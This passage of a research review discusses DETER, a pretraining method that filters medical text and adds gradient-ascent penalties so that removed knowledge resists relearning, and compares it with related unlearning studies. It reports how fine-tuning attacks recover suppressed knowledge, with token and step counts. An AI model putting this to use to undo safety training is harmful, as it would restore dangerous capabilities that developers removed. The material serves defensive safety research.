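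Training the model to imitate a copy of itself saved after 5 percent of pretraining made relearning take 1.4 times as much fine-tuning as filtering did. Gradient ascent on only the medical tokens raised this to between 1.8 and 2.0 times, with about the same general loss. The advantage seemed to persist at 224 million parameters, but Glarou and Jaggi ran only one fine-tuning seed for each penalty and did not try NPO.

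Penalizing only the medical tokens in a document, instead of the whole document, spared biology slightly in one version and showed no improvement in another. In the first version, biology loss rose 1.04 times as much as PubMed loss, compared with 1.11 times when the penalty covered whole documents. The two versions took 2.4 and 2.9 times as many relearning tokens as filtering, compared with 3.1 times for whole documents. There was little to gain because about 70 percent of the tokens in these documents were medical. Choosing tokens could matter more in documents that mix medicine with other subjects.

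DETER also works without its filter, but less well. In the smallest model, the penalty alone made relearning harder, but adding the filter gave a much better trade-off between resistance to relearning and general loss. Without the filter, ordinary steps keep training the model on the medical knowledge that the penalty steps are meant to suppress. Glarou and Jaggi suspect that a larger model would have the capacity to satisfy both objectives, keeping the knowledge while lowering the probability of the penalized text.

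### When to start

Glarou and Jaggi applied the penalty to their main models from the first step. In other runs, they started it after 20 or 60 percent of pretraining and took penalty steps more often to keep the total number the same. They adjusted c to keep general loss similar.

| Parameters | Start | Relearning tokens relative to filtering | Biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 0% | 3.1 | +1.01 |
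| 113M | 20% | 3.0 | +0.90 |
| 113M | 60% | 3.7 | +1.18 |
| 224M | 0% | 4.1 | +0.73 |
| 224M | 20% | 6.1 | +0.72 |
| 224M | 60% | 6.8 | +0.96 |
| 521M | 0% | 13.5 | +0.70 |
| 521M | 60% | 16.0 | +1.02 |

Starting the penalty 60 percent of the way through pretraining gave the most resistance to relearning at every model size, but also did the most damage to knowledge of biology. At 521 million parameters, starting from the beginning gave about 85 percent as much resistance with clearly less damage. The late start's advantage isn't explained by its more frequent penalty steps. When the smallest model was penalized just as often from the beginning, relearning took only 2.8 times as much training as after filtering.

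This doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering works much worse when it starts late, because every model in the table trained on filtered text from the start and only the penalty was added late.

In the runs that started at 60 percent, Glarou and Jaggi also varied the strength of the penalty, c. Raising c at first increased resistance with little rise in general loss. Beyond a certain point, general loss rose quickly and resistance hardly changed. Larger models reached a higher level of resistance before this happened.

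For interventions that shape behavior, the best time to start depends on how the developer will sample from the model. Sam and colleagues, who replaced harmful pages with rewritten pages and refusals, found that starting after 20 or 60 percent of pretraining gave the safest models under ordinary sampling, both before and after instruction tuning. When the developer instead discarded continuations likely to lead to a warning tag, starting at the beginning of pretraining was usually best, but models with a later start held up much better against an attack that searches for strings of characters that provoke harmful answers.

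Glarou and Jaggi oversimplify this study when they summarize it as showing that introducing safety text earlier generally improves robustness to fine-tuning. Sam and colleagues also let the amount of safety text vary with the starting time. They point out that more safety text did not consistently make models safer, so quantity alone can't explain their results, but Glarou and Jaggi isolate timing better by keeping the number of penalty steps fixed.

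### Why ascent may be tolerable here

Gradient ascent often makes finished models collapse, but more than a thousand ascent steps during pretraining left general loss almost unchanged. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that the penalty discourages medical predictions while ordinary training keeps reinforcing useful predictions elsewhere. On this view, the ordinary steps repair most of the damage before the next penalty step. This explanation is a conjecture that no experiment has tested directly.

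Suppose each penalty step does one unit of damage to a subject, and each ordinary step repairs a fixed share of the damage that remains. If the share is 5 percent, as it might be for general English, the damage left just before each penalty step never exceeds 0.08 units. If the share is only 0.1 percent, as it might be for a subject that the filter has thinned out, the damage levels off near 20 units. With no repair, it reaches 1,260 units by the end of pretraining. These shares are invented, but the order matches the results, with medicine hurt most, then biology, then general knowledge. The filter may help because medical text left in the corpus would also repair the damage to medicine.

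The best evidence for the conjecture is a run in which Glarou and Jaggi applied the same ascent loss to the same documents after pretraining, with a KL term in place of the ordinary steps. At 521 million parameters, this made relearning at most 1.06 times as hard as after filtering, compared with 13.5 times for DETER at a similar general loss. But the run changed both the timing of the penalty and the source of repair, so it doesn't isolate the cause.

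Ordinary training steps don't always prevent penalty steps from damaging other capabilities. Mandal and Gottwald alternated gradient ascent with ordinary steps in already trained image generators and still saw catastrophic forgetting. DETER takes 50 ordinary steps for every penalty step, which may be why it fares better. But in DETER runs with shared optimizer states, biology performance collapsed even though the ordinary steps continued. Measuring general loss just after a penalty step and again just before the next would directly test whether the ordinary steps repair the damage.

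Even with separate states, the model still collapses, but the collapse is mostly confined to medicine, the unwanted subject, and the results elsewhere are tolerable. The 521-million-parameter model's loss on PubMed was 11.1 above the baseline's, so it probably predicts this text worse than a uniform guess would. It would presumably write gibberish if asked about an illness.

### Why relearning might slow down

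The low probability of medical text can't by itself explain why models take so long to relearn it. The models with shared states gave that text even lower probabilities and relearned it sooner. Ordinary training also corrects the model most strongly on tokens that a penalty has made nearly impossible.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, put this in general terms. Let S be a score for the unwanted ability and g the gradient of the attacker's loss. One fine-tuning step changes the score by about

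ΔS ≈ −η ∇S · g.

The current value of S does not appear on the right-hand side of the equation, so two models with equally little knowledge of a subject can learn it at different speeds.

Researchers tested whether existing penalties slow learning, using a model with 2 billion parameters that had never trained on the facts about 20 invented authors. They penalized four facts about each author, then fine-tuned the model on eight others. During fine-tuning, a score for how much of those eight facts the model could reproduce rose from 0.11 to 0.33 with the NPO penalty and from 0.03 to 0.26 with RMU. The final scores were lower than without a penalty, but the model still learned a good deal.

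Their own method tries to block the gradient instead. Many networks use activation functions that are flat, or nearly flat, for negative inputs, so a neuron whose input is well below zero passes back almost no gradient. The method finds the neurons that respond most when a disposable copy of the model learns the forbidden subject, then pushes their inputs below zero in the real model. It resisted later fine-tuning better than the existing post-hoc methods they compared it with. DETER's models use an activation function that is completely flat below zero, so repeated ascent may shut off neurons similarly, but Glarou and Jaggi leave the internal cause to future work.

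### Filter errors and other limits

In DETER, medical documents that the classifier misses stay in the ordinary training data, and the penalty can counteract them only if its effect spreads beyond the forget set. The penalty also applies to harmless documents that the classifier ranks too high. If 6 percent of the forget set is harmless, as in the test sample, the model trains against about 0.3 percent of the whole corpus by mistake. The same classifier would make proportionally more of these mistakes for a subject rarer than medicine.

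The reported general loss could understate this damage. Glarou and Jaggi measured it on documents that passed the filter, so it leaves out the harmless documents that the classifier mistook for medicine. The exam questions and outside texts partly make up for this omission.

The researchers pretrained each model only once and repeated only the fine-tuning with different seeds, so the jump from 4 to 13.5 times the cost of filtering between the second and third sizes could be partly due to chance. Medicine also stands in for harmful material in these experiments, but it is common on educational web pages, while instructions for making weapons are rare. A model of a billion parameters is too small to show whether the trend continues in the systems that developers release.

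The most important result for developers is that every model relearned the harmful material during fine-tuning. The most resistant model took 2.09 million tokens, roughly the text of a few hundred research papers, or about 51 steps.

### Why other filtered models held out for longer

These figures seem to contradict earlier studies. The filtered models here caught up after about 0.1 million tokens, but those of Shilov and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues stayed behind for tens or hundreds of millions. The table compares the three experiments, which were meant to remove knowledge of medicine, biology and biological threats, respectively.

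| | Medicine | Biology | Biological threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.03 billion | 254 million | 6.9 billion |
| Measure | Loss on PubMed papers | Loss on Wikipedia articles | Accuracy on exam questions |
| Tokens withstood after filtering | 0.10 million | 85–92 million | 305 million, when the test ended |
| Share of pretraining tokens | 0.0005% | 2.3–2.5% | At least 0.055% |
| Unwanted tokens per step | 41,000 | 260,000 | 33,000 |

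Much of the difference between the first two columns comes from the unfiltered baseline's training data. Shilov and colleagues trained their baseline on Wikipedia's biology articles and tested it on other such articles, so a filtered model had to make up for well over 100 million tokens of similar text. Glarou and Jaggi's baseline had learned medicine from educational web pages but was tested on research papers. The filtered model learned the style and vocabulary of research papers in a few steps of training on them, which was enough to close a gap of only about 0.2 in the loss.

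When the filtered model with 521 million parameters reached the baseline's PubMed loss, it still had not learned the medicine. Its loss on medical questions was 1.54 above the baseline's, slightly more than the 1.37 before fine-tuning. The DETER model's gap shrank from 5.33 to 2.32, which was still large. A test based on correct answers would therefore have given much larger token counts for both models.

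Batch size also inflates the contrast, because Shilov and colleagues used about six times as many unwanted tokens in each step. Their weakly filtered model lasted 325 steps and Glarou and Jaggi's lasted about three, so the gap is about 100 times in steps, compared with roughly 700 times in tokens.

O'Brien and colleagues required correct answers to specialized questions, which are harder to achieve than a lower loss. They also used a fixed learning rate of 0.00002, while Glarou and Jaggi searched for the rate at which each model relearned fastest. With AdamW, the best rates in that search were 25 to 50 times higher. Large models usually need lower rates, but an attack with a tuned rate might still have succeeded sooner. Model size alone probably does not explain the longer resistance, since the larger filtered models in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment relearned slightly faster.

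Token counts from different studies therefore can't be compared directly, and the 20-fold gain from DETER can't be multiplied by the 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' study. We won't know whether the penalty would add anything to a filter as durable as theirs until someone trains both models on the same corpus and tests them on the same questions.
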